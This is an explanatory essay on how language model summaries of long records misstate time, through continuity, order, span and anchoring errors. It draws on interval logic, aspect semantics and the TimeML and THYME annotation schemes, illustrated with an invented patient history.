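# Measuring whether language model summaries get time right when events are spread over years

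## What it means for a summary to get time wrong

People often use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize material that is too long to read, such as medical files, case histories, and years of correspondence. A summary can mention only real events and still mislead about time. It can put an event in the wrong year, reverse the order of two events, make a short period seem long, or present several separate periods as one continuous period. These mistakes are easy to miss because checking whether each event happened doesn't reveal them.

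Here is an invented record of one patient's life over about ten years:

- The patient took a drug from March to August 2009 (six months), from January to March 2014 (three months) and from October 2018 to June 2019 (nine months).
- The patient lost a job in February 2012 and found another 14 months later.
- The patient divorced in 2016.

And here are four summary sentences that get it wrong.

| Error | Faulty sentence | What the record supports |
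|---|---|---|
| Continuity error | The patient took the drug from 2009 to 2019. | Three courses, 18 months in all |
| Order error | The patient lost a job after getting divorced. | Job loss in 2012, divorce in 2016 |
| Span error | The patient was out of work for three years. | 14 months out of work |
| Anchoring error | The patient divorced in 2015. | Divorce in 2016 |

A continuity error presents separate episodes as one unbroken period. For example, suppose a patient's record supports a total of a year and a half of treatment, in separate episodes between 2009 and 2019. The summary "took the drug from 2009 to 2019" has the correct dates for the first start and last stop, but a reader will think treatment lasted about ten years. The difference matters a great deal to a doctor worried about the effects of long-term use.

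An order error puts two events in the wrong sequence, explicitly or by implication. A span error gives the wrong length, start or end for an event or period. An anchoring error attaches a real event to the wrong date, visit or period, or supplies a date that the source does not support. One mistake can be two of these types. Moving the divorce to 2015 is an anchoring error that keeps the events in order, but moving it to 2011 is also an order error because it puts the divorce before the job loss.

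Anchoring errors occur in practice. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, notes from emergency patients' earlier hospital stays and asked for one-line summaries of the patients. With the first prompts, which contained no worked examples, the model attributed earlier events to the current visit often enough that the researchers changed their method.

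Existing classifications of summary errors cover some of these mistakes. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts the errors in news summaries into seven categories. A wrong time or place counts as a "circumstance error", and a wrong sequence counts as a "discourse link error". In the paper's example of a circumstance error, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and a summary puts the approval in 2014. The scheme has no category for separate episodes merged into one. An annotator might label "took the drug from 2009 to 2019" a circumstance error, or might accept it because both years are correct. This mistake has no settled name, so "continuity error" is only a working label.

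### Events, states and episodes

Whether a sentence about time is wrong depends partly on whether it describes an event or a state. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) distinguishes events, which happen, from states, which hold and involve no change. Running and buying are events, while owning and loving are states. The same verb can describe either: "she is making a cake" describes an event, and "she makes a great host" describes a state. In the invented record, the divorce and the job loss are events. Being out of work is a state that began with one event in February 2012 and ended with another in April 2013. However, *Structured Interpretation of Temporal Relations* (2018), which sets out a way of marking up time in text, uses "event" more broadly, to include states.

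Taking a drug is hard to classify as either an event or a state. Each dose is an event, but six months of doses is more like a habit, which *Structured Interpretation of Temporal Relations* treats as the state of a regularly repeating event, such as going to the gym three times a week. Habits have gaps. Someone who takes a pill every morning is not taking one at noon, but nobody would say that the treatment has stopped. So if an episode is one uninterrupted occurrence of something that may happen several times, someone has to decide what counts as an interruption.

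Researchers who study drug use in populations set a maximum gap to decide whether two periods of treatment count as one. Under the rule in *Computation of adherence to medication and visualization of medication histories in R*, two supplies of a drug belong to the same treatment episode if the time between the end of one and the start of the next is within a limit the researcher has chosen. *A methodological framework for constructing opioid agonist therapy episodes* applies such a rule to pharmacy records of treatment for opioid addiction. It allows gaps of up to six days for buprenorphine/naloxone, five for methadone and three for injectable treatment, so a week without methadone ends the episode. Other researchers could reasonably choose other limits, and a summary that leaves out a missed weekend is hardly wrong. The choice makes no difference for the invented patient, whose gaps of 52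 and 54 months would separate treatment episodes under any sensible rule.

Some facts, such as a family history of depression, have no obvious correct date. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives every item in a hospital discharge summary a time label, and they concede that this may force artificial dates on things like family history or long-term substance use.

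### Faithful, true and complete

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses "summarizing" to mean producing a shorter version of a document while keeping its information content. A summary is faithful when its source, the document or set of documents being summarized, supports everything in the summary. Temporal faithfulness means that the source supports what the summary states or implies about time.

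Whether a summary is faithful to its source is a separate question from whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and one written by a model both include "2016". The year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination, their term for content that comes from outside the source. (An intrinsic hallucination garbles content that the source does contain.) A summary can also be faithful and false, as it would be if a clerk had typed 2016 into the patient's record for a divorce that took place in 2017 and the summary repeated that date.

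Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. That seems right for a news story, but it is a poor rule for the patient's history, because almost nobody can look up when a stranger took a drug the way they could look up the year of a London election. When the source is the only evidence, a date it doesn't support is a guess, and readers can't tell whether it is right.

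A summary has to leave things out, and it can leave out dates without getting time wrong. "The patient has taken the drug three times and is divorced" contains no dates, but all of it is correct. Whether the summary should have included them is a question of completeness, and the answer depends on what the reader needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore score three things separately: whether the system captured the events, whether each event keeps its meaning, and whether its time label is correct. They also tell the model that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one." For example, if a patient admitted in 2010 quit smoking seven years earlier, the right label is 2003, with no month.

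*The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) gives an example of a dropped date. A speaker called Caroline says that she went to a support group the night before, on 7 May, and talked for about ten minutes about coming out to her parents. A model compressed this to say that Caroline attended a support group, shared her experience and found it meaningful. Someone who later wants to know when this happened can't find out from the summary, although nothing in it is false.

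An omission is harder to tell from an error when the remaining words imply something about time. Readers tend to assume that a story runs in order. From "The patient lost a job, divorced and found new work", most people would conclude that the divorce fell between the two jobs. In fact, it came about three years after the patient started the new one. Leaving out the dates was fine, but listing the events out of order without them was an order error.

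A single verb form can carry this sort of implication. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, studied the notes that models write about users for other models to read later. A user who says "I am working at Corvida" hints that the job may be temporary, but a note that reads "The user works at Corvida" loses the hint. The researchers call this a miscommunication "in which nothing false is said". They gave three models matched pairs of statements that differed only in this verb form. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "am working" to the simple present and kept the tense of the matching "I work" statement. The opposite never happened.

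Each of their tests involved one short conversation, not a history spread over years, and the lost hint did not affect every reader. One model, GLM-5.2, acted without checking first on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Other models showed a smaller difference, none, or the reverse. The flattening is strictly an omission, but it is closely related to the continuity error. If a note from November 2018 contains the words "takes the drug", with any sign of a temporary course lost, a reader in 2021 may well assume that the patient still takes it.

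### Why long histories are hard to summarize

Lapata and Lascarides (2006), in *Learning Sentence-internal Temporal Relations*, observed that a summary can mislead about the timing in its source documents if the summarizer ignores temporal relations, such as whether one event came before, during or after another. They gave this as a reason for their work and did not measure how often it happens. Texts often leave the order of events implicit. In a three-sentence story that they borrow, John kisses a girl he met at a party, walks home, and remembers talking to her and asking her name. The conversation comes last in the text but took place before John left the party. No "before" or "after" marks this, so readers work it out from tense, word meaning and common sense. A summarizer that merges several documents also has to fit together events from all of them, and perhaps no single document contains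 the full sequence.

Medical records combine most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues note that even a single discharge summary may repeat events, present them out of order, and date them only relative to other events.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined about 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* reports that half the text in resident physicians' notes was copied, and that the share rose from 2017 onward. Neither study concerns summaries, but copying could introduce timing errors into one. Suppose a doctor writes in February 2014 that the invented patient "restarted the drug last month", and a colleague pastes the line into a note from 2016. "Last month" now refers to the wrong year. Similarly,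 if a medication list from 2009 is copied into every note until 2013, a model that reads those notes could understandably conclude that the patient never stopped taking the drug.

Relative dates cause trouble even when a summary doesn't copy them. To date the patient's new job, a summarizer has to find the date of the job loss, February 2012, and add 14 months to get April 2013. If it starts from the wrong event, it gets the wrong date. *Temporal information extraction from mental health records* recounts the results of a 2012 competition on hospital records in which 37% of the date and time expressions were relative. The ten best systems converted about 67% of all date and time expressions to the correct standard values, but only 32% of the relative ones. Today's models are far more capable than those systems, so the figures are better evidence of what is difficult than of how often a current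 model would fail.

Compression can also remove time information. Kyrkewood had a model shorten parts of ten long conversations to a few sentences each, and found that about 3% of time expressions, 5% of event mentions and 8% of names survived word for word. The count somewhat overstates the loss because it treats a paraphrased date as lost. The prompt also asked for facts, decisions and plans but didn't mention dates, so omitting them was in a sense consistent with the instructions.

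*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared ways of storing long conversations by asking questions about time. Original text with time stamps scored 50.2%, while GraphRAG, which stores summarized material, scored 7.5%. Original text without explicit time stamps scored only 14.0%, so summarizing can't account for the whole gap.

*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes summarizing a patient's medical notes as reasoning over hundreds of pages, following conditions as they change, and handling notes that contradict and repeat one another. It also suggests that models would probably not learn to do this from general training. Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, which tested models with no special training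 for the task. The models identified the key events well enough but struggled to keep the chronology coherent over long narratives.

Evidence about such errors comes from several sources. Logicians have worked out when a statement about an interval is true. Annotators have marked events and times in texts by hand, and researchers have scored models on how well they recover those marks. Experts have audited real summaries. Other researchers have planted errors to test whether automatic checkers detect them, or have changed a model's instructions to see whether the errors go away. Much of the data covers hours or a single hospital stay rather than decades, and nobody appears to have published how often the continuity error occurs.

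## Intervals, gaps and ordering: when a statement about time is false

A claim about time is easier to check if we treat each event or state as an interval with a start and an end. *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (Allen, 1983) lists every way two intervals can relate. Allen wanted computers to reason about time without dates, because much of what people know about time is relative. For example, someone may know that a letter arrived while John was away without knowing when either happened.

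There are 13 possible relations between two time intervals. Twelve of them form six pairs of converses, where each converse is the same relation with the two intervals swapped. The remaining relation, "equals", is its own converse.

| Relation | Converse | What it requires | Example of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X before Y | Y after X | X ends, and Y starts some time later | A job that ended in 2012 and a job that began in 2013 |
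| X meets Y | Y met by X | Y starts exactly when X ends | A job and the unemployment that follows it |
| X overlaps Y | Y overlapped by X | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, and X ends before Y | An old job and a new one that began before the old one ended |
| X starts Y | Y started by X | They start together, and X ends first | A probation period and the job |
| X during Y | Y contains X | X starts after Y and ends before Y | Parental leave and the job |
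| X finishes Y | Y finished by X | They end together, and X starts later | A notice period and the job |
| X equals Y | Y equals X | They start together and end together | A job and a work permit that lasts exactly as long |

Allen's "overlaps" is narrower than the everyday word. Most people would say that parental leave overlaps with a job, but Allen's term for that relation is "during".

The list is complete because two intervals have only four end points to compare. Each end point of X can fall before, at or after each end point of Y. These four comparisons have 81 combinations of outcomes, but Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that only 13 are possible for intervals that start before they end.

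### Working out what follows

In the invented record, the first course of the drug came before the job loss, and the job loss came before the divorce. So the first course came before the divorce, even if no document in the file mentions both. In general, if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C, because A ends before B starts, B starts before it ends, and B ends before C starts. Logicians call this inference composition.

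Composition doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose someone's job at a shop overlaps a later job at a café, and the café job overlaps a later job at a school. The shop job ended and the school job began during the café job, but these facts don't determine which happened first. The shop job could therefore be before the school job, meet it or overlap it.

Composing two relations sometimes rules nothing out. For example, if a file shows only that a patient finished a course of treatment before getting divorced, and was also out of work at some time before the divorce, any of the 13 relations could hold between the treatment and the unemployment. The file would not support a summary that puts one of them first. Sakhawat and colleagues report that 97 of the 169 ways to compose two relations give a single relation.

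The temporal closure of a set of statements is everything about order and timing that follows from them. Allen's method for finding it starts from a network that records which relations are possible between each pair of intervals. When someone adds a fact, the program composes it with the facts already there, removes the relations that are no longer possible, and repeats until nothing changes.

In Allen's example, someone touches a switch to turn on a light while John is out of the room. Later, John is in the room when the light goes out. If John had been there before the light came on, he would have been there while the other person was touching the switch, which the first fact rules out. So a reader can infer that he came in after the touch or at the moment it ended, although this conclusion appears in neither sentence of the story.

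Closure matters for checking summaries because sources leave the order of many events unstated. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 short narratives and labeled the relation between every pair of selected events. In an average narrative, 88.7% of those relations followed from two others in a single step. A checker that accepted only orderings the source states would reject many correct summaries.

### Testing whether the statements fit together

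A set of statements is satisfiable if some arrangement of the events on a timeline makes all of them true. Suppose a summary of the patient's life contains these three claims:

- The patient found work before the second course of the drug began.
- The patient divorced after the second course ended.
- The patient was still out of work at the time of the divorce.

The claims can't all be true, though each sounds reasonable on its own. Rewriting them as constraints on start and end points shows why. The unemployment ended before the second course started, the course started before it ended, the course ended before the divorce, and the divorce came before the unemployment ended. Together, these constraints imply that the unemployment ended before it ended, which is impossible.

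Sakhawat and colleagues test whether a set of statements about time can all be true together. They turn every relation into constraints on end points, merge the points that must coincide, and look for a loop that contains at least one "earlier than". If there is no such loop, the statements are satisfiable. The test is exact when each pair of events has one definite relation.

The researchers' own labels also failed this test, and were unsatisfiable in 32 of the 360 narratives. Every violation had the same form: A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. These can't all be true, because if A ends when B starts, and B takes any time at all, then A is over before C starts.

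A summary can pass the consistency test and still be wrong. "The patient lost a job after getting divorced" describes a possible sequence of events, but not what happened to this patient, so the check has to include the source. Vilain, Kautz and van Beek, in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning*, show how to find which relations a set of facts allows between two events: add each of the 13 possible relations to the facts in turn and see whether the result is still consistent. For a summary, there are three possible outcomes. If the source rules out the relation in the summary, the summary contradicts the source. If the source rules out the other 12, it entails the relation. Otherwise the source leaves the relation open, and a summary that states one relation is unfaithful even if it happens to be right.

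Doing this for every possible set of facts is hard. Allen's method guarantees consistency only among three intervals at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that involves four. Vilain and colleagues proved that finding the closure and testing satisfiability are both NP-complete, so no known method handles every case without the work growing exponentially.

Either-or facts cause the difficulty. If a note records only that a patient never took two drugs at once, we know that one came first but not which. Uncertainty about a single end point is much easier to handle. In an example from Vilain and colleagues, John starts his newspaper before his coffee and finishes it before his last sip, but he may or may not have finished it before his first. Allen's method quickly finds everything that follows from facts like these. For the handful of events in a typical summary, even the slow methods are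 probably fast enough.

### Why treatment with gaps is not an interval

None of this can yet describe the patient's treatment, because an interval in Allen's sense has no gaps. Akinkunmi (2017) explains in *The Problem of Coincidence in A Theory of Temporal Multiple Recurrence* that two separate intervals don't add up to an interval. A single interval that covers both also covers the gap between them.

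Ladkin (1986), in *Primitives and Units for Time Specification*, therefore extended Allen's system to unions of intervals, for events that stop and start again. The original problem, according to *The Logic of Time Representation*, was how to represent processes that can be interrupted. Ladkin calls an interval without gaps "convex" and one with gaps "non-convex". A non-convex interval divides into its largest unbroken pieces, here the patient's three courses of the drug. Its convex hull is the single interval from the start of the first piece to the end of the last.

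Ladkin then defines two lengths. The "duration" is the sum of the pieces, and the "diameter" is the length of the hull. They are equal only when there are no gaps. For the invented patient, counting the first and last months in full:

- Duration: 6 + 3 + 9 = 18 months
- Diameter: 6 + 52 + 3 + 54 + 9 = 124 months

A summary makes a continuity error when it treats the hull, the whole span from the first dose to the last, as continuous treatment. For example, "The patient took the drug from March 2009 to June 2019" implies 124 months of treatment, about 6.9 times the 18 months the patient spent on the drug.

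The error also leads to false conclusions about other events. Allen notes that if something holds throughout an interval, it holds throughout any shorter interval inside it. The hull contains the job loss, the 14 months out of work and the divorce. The patient had been off the drug for more than two years when they lost the job, but anyone who believes the continuous version will conclude that the patient was on it during all three events, and may wonder whether it had something to do with the job loss.

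When an interval has gaps, claims about the whole should be kept separate from claims about the pieces. Bleisinger and Kröll, in *Representation of Non-Convex Time Intervals and Propagation of Non-Convex Relations*, give each relation separate parts for the two. The hull of the treatment, from first dose to last, contains the divorce, but no single course does. Ladkin also distinguishes relations that hold "always" from those that hold "sometimes". Suppose the patient had three rounds of therapy, one for each course of the drug, but was taking the drug during only one of them. Then "had therapy while taking the drug" is sometimes true, but many readers would take it to mean always.

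Akinkunmi's formal theory of repetition fits only part of the problem. In it, something recurs over an interval if it happens again and again with no time in between, like the days of the week. In most of the theory, each repetition also has a fixed length. This works well for doses within one course, if each repetition consists of taking a pill and then waiting 24 hours. By that definition, the daily routine recurs from March to August 2009 but not from 2009 to 2019, because nothing in the routine can fill a gap of 52 months. Akinkunmi discusses dropping the fixed-length requirement, but the repetitions would still have to follow one another directly.

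### How wording decides the matter

Whether a sentence about the treatment is false depends on how much it claims. States have what linguists call the subinterval property. *Aspect* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, 2020) defines this to mean that a state that is true over an interval is also true over every interval inside it. If the patient was out of work from February 2012 to April 2013, they were out of work in August 2012.

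Some activities behave the same way. *The scope of for-adverbials* (Champollion, 2011) gives an example in which John ran from 3 to 5 pm, which entails that he ran from 3 to 4 pm. But if John ran a mile from 3 to 5 pm, it doesn't follow that he ran a mile from 3 to 4 pm, because running a mile has a finish and he hadn't reached it by 4 pm. Taking a drug year after year has no built-in finish, so it works like running. "Took the drug from 2009 to 2019" should therefore entail "took the drug from 2010 to 2013", and the record contradicts the second statement.

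Habits have gaps, so the property can't hold strictly, and Champollion calls it an idealization. Context usually supplies a grain, a unit of time fine enough for the purpose. In Champollion's example, a patient "took two pills for a month", which means two pills each day in a conversation about daily doses.

Champollion describes a precise test, due to the linguists Deo and Piñango, for whether someone did something for a certain period. The test divides the period into equal cells, whose size depends on context. The claim is true if every cell overlaps with at least one occurrence. "Mary biked to the store for two months" might need a trip every week, but not every hour.

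The claim about the invented patient fails this test at any reasonable cell length. If each cell is a day or a month, most cells are empty. Even with calendar years, the patient took the drug in only four of the 11 years from 2009 to 2019 (2009, 2014, 2018 and 2019). Dividing the 124 months into four equal cells still leaves one empty. The claim passes only with three cells or fewer, each at least 41 months long, which is too long a unit for tracking medication. Champollion thinks the test is too lenient in other ways and begins repairing it by making it stricter, which wouldn't make the claim pass.

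"Took it on and off" is different because it makes the gaps explicit, so it doesn't entail that the patient was taking the drug in any particular year. *Path Consistency in a Network of Non-Convex Intervals* offers a formal counterpart, an interval for a recurring period whose number of occurrences may be unknown. "The patient took the drug on and off from 2009 to 2019" is therefore faithful to the record, but vague. It could describe 18 months of treatment or 100, and it may suggest more stopping and starting than three courses in ten years. "Took the drug in three courses between 2009 and 2019, for 18 months in all" avoids both problems and is only slightly longer.

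"Has been vomiting since June" allows gaps without mentioning them, because nobody vomits for months without a break. Lund (2021), in *Pluractionality in progress*, distinguishes iterative readings, in which events follow one another on a single occasion, from habitual readings, in which they happen over a much longer period. Lund's evidence comes from Balinese, where one combination of verb forms allows the iterative reading but not the habitual one. In English, "was vomiting when the ambulance came" is naturally iterative, and "has been vomiting since June" has to cover repeated bouts over a longer time. (THYME, a scheme for annotating clinical notes, has an INTERMITTENT label for cases like this.)

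A summary can say that a patient vomited from June to October if the vomiting recurred every few days during that period. If the patient was sick for a week in June, well all summer, and sick again in October, the same sentence would lead a doctor to look for the wrong kind of illness. The wording sets no exact limit on the gaps between episodes, but it doesn't cover four healthy months.

Summaries can also easily confuse two uses of the perfect, the verb form in "has been". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) lists both among the four uses that the linguist Bernard Comrie distinguished. The perfect of persistent situation describes something that began in the past and still continues, as in "has been taking the drug since 2009". The experiential perfect means only that something has happened at least once, as in "has taken the drug". A model that changes "has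 taken the drug, first in 2009" to "has been taking the drug since 2009" makes a continuity error.

The present perfect also ties a claim to the time of writing, so "has been taking the drug since October" is true in November 2018 but becomes false if repeated in a summary written in 2021.

"Worked there for ten years" can be true despite weekends, holidays and probably a long parental leave. This is partly because a duration given in years leaves out short gaps, and partly because "worked there" usually describes employment, which continues when the employee isn't working. Two separate stints of five years are harder to judge. Some people would accept "worked there for ten years" as a total, while others would feel misled on learning that the person had left for a decade in the middle.

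The same ambiguity affects the patient's record. "The patient took the drug for 18 months" has the correct total, but most readers will picture a single course. The sentence is false by Deo and Piñango's test because the record has no 18-month period of continuous treatment. Adding "in all" corrects it. So a summary can contain a continuity error even when the number of months is right.

### Is the continuous version false or only vague?

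"Took the drug from 2009 to 2019" could be defended as a loose way of talking, since people round all the time and a summary is supposed to be rough. Allen observed that references to time in English are often "implicit and vague", and wanted the grain of reasoning to vary with the subject, with days or years for history and nanoseconds for computer hardware. An illness may have no exact first day, and Sakhawat and colleagues mention fuzzy versions of Allen's relations for events whose boundaries are gradual or unclear.

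This argument excuses imprecise start and end dates, but not the gap in treatment between them. "From 2009 to 2019" could describe anything from nine years (the end of 2009 to the start of 2019) to 11 years, and it would be pedantic to call the sentence false because treatment began in March. But even nine years is 108 months, six times as long as the actual treatment.

The vagueness of "in treatment" doesn't make the gap count as treatment either. A patient who missed a few days of pills might be a borderline case. But in 2011 this patient had not taken the drug for well over a year and would not take it again until 2014, which is too long to be borderline under any sensible limit on gaps.

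The writer more plausibly meant only the outer limits. Akinkunmi separates claims that are true throughout an interval from claims that are true somewhere within it, and English can express both. "The patient took the drug between 2009 and 2019" can mean that the patient took it at some point in those years. "First took the drug in 2009 and last took it in 2019" is correct. In a table, "2009–2019" is right under the heading "first and last use", wrong under "period of treatment", and unclear with no heading. An auditor should therefore look at the format before calling a bare date range an error. In an ordinary sentence, though, "took the drug from 2009 to 2019" means that the patient took it throughout those years.

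Another argument for leniency is that the sentence only suggests continuity and doesn't entail it. Linguists often test this by adding a denial. If the denial sounds fine, the sentence only suggested the thing denied. And "the patient took the drug from 2009 to 2019, with two long breaks" does sound fine. But so does "everyone came except Bob", and "everyone came" is still false if Bob stayed home. The extra phrase changes the claim. I find this comparison persuasive,

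 though a linguist could reasonably dispute it.

For judging a summary, the dispute makes little difference, because temporal faithfulness covers what a summary implies as well as what it states.

### Order, stated and suggested

The same distinctions apply to order, but order is more often only suggested. "The patient lost a job after getting divorced" entails an order, which the record shows is wrong. "The patient got divorced. The patient lost a job" only suggests an order, because adding "though not in that order" would not contradict either sentence.

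Writers often depart from chronological order. In the 360 passages by Sakhawat and colleagues, 23.9% of the 80,406 pairs in which one event came before the other were told in reverse order, and only 90 passages were chronological throughout. The researchers wrote the passages themselves and included literary pieces with flashbacks, so the percentage isn't an estimate for medical files or letters. It does show that a reader can't determine the order of events from the order of sentences alone.

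Good writers mark such departures. In one of the narratives, the reader learns late on that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", before an interview described much earlier in the passage. The past perfect, here "had been", places an event before some other moment in the past, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A summary can therefore state an order without using "before" or "after". "The patient lost a job in 2012 and had divorced" puts the divorce first, so if the divorce came later, the word "had" makes the order wrong.

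When a summary drops these markers but keeps the sentences in their original order, a flashback reads as the next event. The risk is greatest in a narrative paragraph, since a list of diagnoses under a heading suggests little about order.

Some loose ordering is acceptable at a coarse grain. A summary of ten years may mention a patient's blood test and scan in either order if both happened on the same afternoon. Coarse dates can also leave the order open, as in "lost a job and got divorced in the 2010s", which is faithful to the record. But the job loss and the divorce were about four years apart, so calling them simultaneous would be false at any reasonable grain.

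Gaps make the order of events harder to state. Suppose a patient took a drug in three courses and lost their job between the first and second. Neither "before" nor "after" is right for the treatment as a whole. Replacing the three courses with their hull, the single interval from the start of the first to the end of the last, implies that the patient lost the job while taking the drug, which is false for every course. A faithful summary has to place the job loss relative to a specific course.

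## Annotation schemes for events and time in text

To compare the timing in a summary with that in a long source, someone has to turn both texts into lists of events, dates and relations. Annotation schemes are sets of tags, with rules for applying them, that let people do this by hand. Researchers treat the finished labels as gold annotation, the correct answers used to score a program. They usually also measure how often two people who label the same text independently agree. A program can score perfectly and still miss every gap in a patient's treatment if the scheme has no way to mark gaps.

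### One sentence in TimeML

Most of these schemes descend from TimeML, a markup language from the early 2000s. Saurí, Littman and colleagues (2004), in *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1*, give the rules for applying it. This sentence about the invented patient shows the main ones:

> The patient began treatment in March 2009, took the drug twice a day, stopped in August 2009 and restarted in January 2014.

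An annotator first tags the events and the time expressions.

| Words | Tag | Details |
|---|---|---|
| began, stopped, restarted | EVENT | Class ASPECTUAL, for starting, stopping or continuing something |
| treatment, took | EVENT | Class OCCURRENCE |
| March 2009, August 2009, January 2014 | TIMEX3 | Type DATE, with the values 2009-03, 2009-08 and 2014-01 |
| twice a day | TIMEX3 | Type SET, with the value P1D (a period of one day) and the frequency 2X |

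The last row appears in the file as `<TIMEX3 tid="t4" type="SET" value="P1D" freq="2X">twice a day</TIMEX3>`. A SET is a time that repeats. The other types are DATE, TIME (of day) and DURATION (as in "for two months").

The annotator then adds links. Temporal links (TLINKs) relate events to times and to each other. Aspectual links (ALINKs) connect a verb such as "began" to the event whose start, end or continuation it marks.

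| Link | From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLINK | began | IS_INCLUDED | March 2009 |
| TLINK | took | IS_INCLUDED | twice a day |
| TLINK | stopped | IS_INCLUDED | August 2009 |
| TLINK | restarted | IS_INCLUDED | January 2014 |
| ALINK | began | INITIATES | treatment |
| ALINK | stopped | TERMINATES | treatment |
| ALINK | restarted | REINITIATES | treatment |

TLINKs have 13 possible relations, which differ slightly from Allen's 13. TimeML has no label for partial overlap. Instead it has DURING, for something that lasts throughout a stated period, and IDENTITY, for two mentions of the same event, such as "drove to Boston" and "his drive".

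This markup preserves the gap in treatment, because one link marks the end of treatment in August 2009 and another marks its restart in January 2014. The summary sentence "took the drug from 2009 to 2014" would produce neither link, so anyone comparing the two sets of tags could spot the continuity error. But this depends on the word "restarted". If the file instead had one note from 2009 and one from 2014, each reading "started the drug", neither would call for a REINITIATES link, and the annotator would have to work out whether the patient stopped in between.

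TimeML can also record episodes by splitting one verb into several instances. Saurí and colleagues give "John taught on Monday and Tuesday" two instances of teaching, each with its own date. "The patient took the drug in 2009, 2014 and 2018" would get three instances. For "John taught 150 times last year", the only practical choice is one instance with a count of 150, which records how many times he taught but not the date of each.

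Annotations made under some of the guidelines would not reveal a continuity error. Annotators give an event with a range of dates one link to its start date and another to its end date, whether the text says "from July 1 to August 15" or "between 6:00 p.m. and 8:00 p.m." An annotator who followed the guidelines literally would therefore mark "took the drug between 2009 and 2019" and "took the drug from 2009 to 2019" the same way, although only the second necessarily means continuous treatment.

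The guidelines also leave many habits untagged. One of their examples is an official who "has resorted to regular use of corporate planes for political travel". Saurí and colleagues don't tag this because it describes a pattern of activity without referring to specific events. By the same reasoning, "the patient has made regular use of the drug" might get no tag, although such a sentence can conceal a gap of several years.

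The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made TimeML an international standard, ISO-TimeML, in *Language resource management* (2012). An earlier committee draft, ISO's *Language resource management* (2008), defines a temporal interval as an "uninterrupted stretch of time" with no holes. In Ladkin's terms, such an interval is convex. The patient's three courses of treatment therefore need three intervals, and an annotator who uses only one records their convex hull, which includes the gaps between courses.

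### THYME and medical notes

THYME (Temporal Histories of Your Medical Events) adapts ISO-TimeML to medical records. *Temporal Annotation in the Clinical Domain* (Styler, Bethard and colleagues, 2014) describes the scheme and a collection of 1,254 Mayo Clinic notes about patients with brain or colon cancer. One aim of the work was to help doctors by summarizing a patient's record at the time of a visit.

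An event in THYME is anything that would appear on a detailed timeline of the patient's care or life. A drug's name counts as an event because it stands for the patient taking the drug. In "Lariam twice daily", for example, "twice daily" describes how often the patient takes Lariam.

Each event gets a label called DocTimeRel for its relation to the date of the note. The label can be "before", "before and overlapping", "overlapping" or "after". In a November 2018 note about the invented patient, the job loss would be "before". The current course of the drug would be "before and overlapping", since it began in October, and a planned blood test would be "after". Doctors sometimes update part of a note without changing its date, so THYME also allows a section to have its own date.

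This label could help expose continuity errors. If a note from 2011 mentions the drug and puts it entirely in the past, a summary that describes the patient as taking it without a break from 2009 to 2019 must be wrong. But someone has to compare notes from different years to see this, since DocTimeRel relates an event only to the note that mentions it.

The annotators then use narrative containers, which are periods or events that other events fall inside. They put each event in a container and then put the containers in order. Linking every pair of events would take far too long, since 100 events make 4,950 pairs. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has emergency surgery on December 19th and bleeds during the initial incision. The annotator marks that December 19th contains the surgery, the surgery contains the incision, and the incision contains the bleeding. A program can then infer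 that the bleeding happened on December 19th.

In the first part of the collection that Styler and colleagues released, 64% of the 7,935 links are CONTAINS and only 13% are BEFORE. The labels should therefore be more useful for finding anchoring errors than errors in the order of events on the same day. The annotators deliberately left out orderings that can be inferred only from medical knowledge, such as a biopsy coming before its pathology report. Most had trained in linguistics, and many found it frustrating to leave these orderings out once they had learned the patterns.

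Annotators need to be careful with containers when treatment has gaps. "While she underwent chemo" works as a container for a single course of chemotherapy. But if an annotator made one container of the invented patient's treatment from 2009 to 2019, a program would place the job loss and the divorce inside it, as if they had happened during treatment.

THYME also separates confirmed events, labeled ACTUAL, from suspected ones, labeled HEDGED. If a doctor writes that a rash "appears to be measles" while waiting for a test, the diagnosis is HEDGED. Confusing the two can make a summary's dates wrong as well as its facts. If the doctor suspected measles on Monday and the test confirmed it on Thursday, a summary that puts the confirmed diagnosis on Monday contains an anchoring error.

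### Vomiting, swelling and the INTERMITTENT label

The part of THYME that deals with symptoms that come and go is an attribute called contextual aspect, which can mark an event as INTERMITTENT. Styler and colleagues explain it with two sentences:

- "She has been vomiting since June." The annotator marks the vomiting as INTERMITTENT, on the assumption that there were times since June when she wasn't vomiting.
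- "She has had swelling since June." The annotator doesn't use the label, on the assumption that the swelling was constant.

The sentences have nearly the same form, so the difference comes from what readers know about vomiting and swelling. Wording can override this knowledge. "Occasional swelling" would be INTERMITTENT, as "occasional bouts of fever" is, although the scheme normally treats fever as constant.

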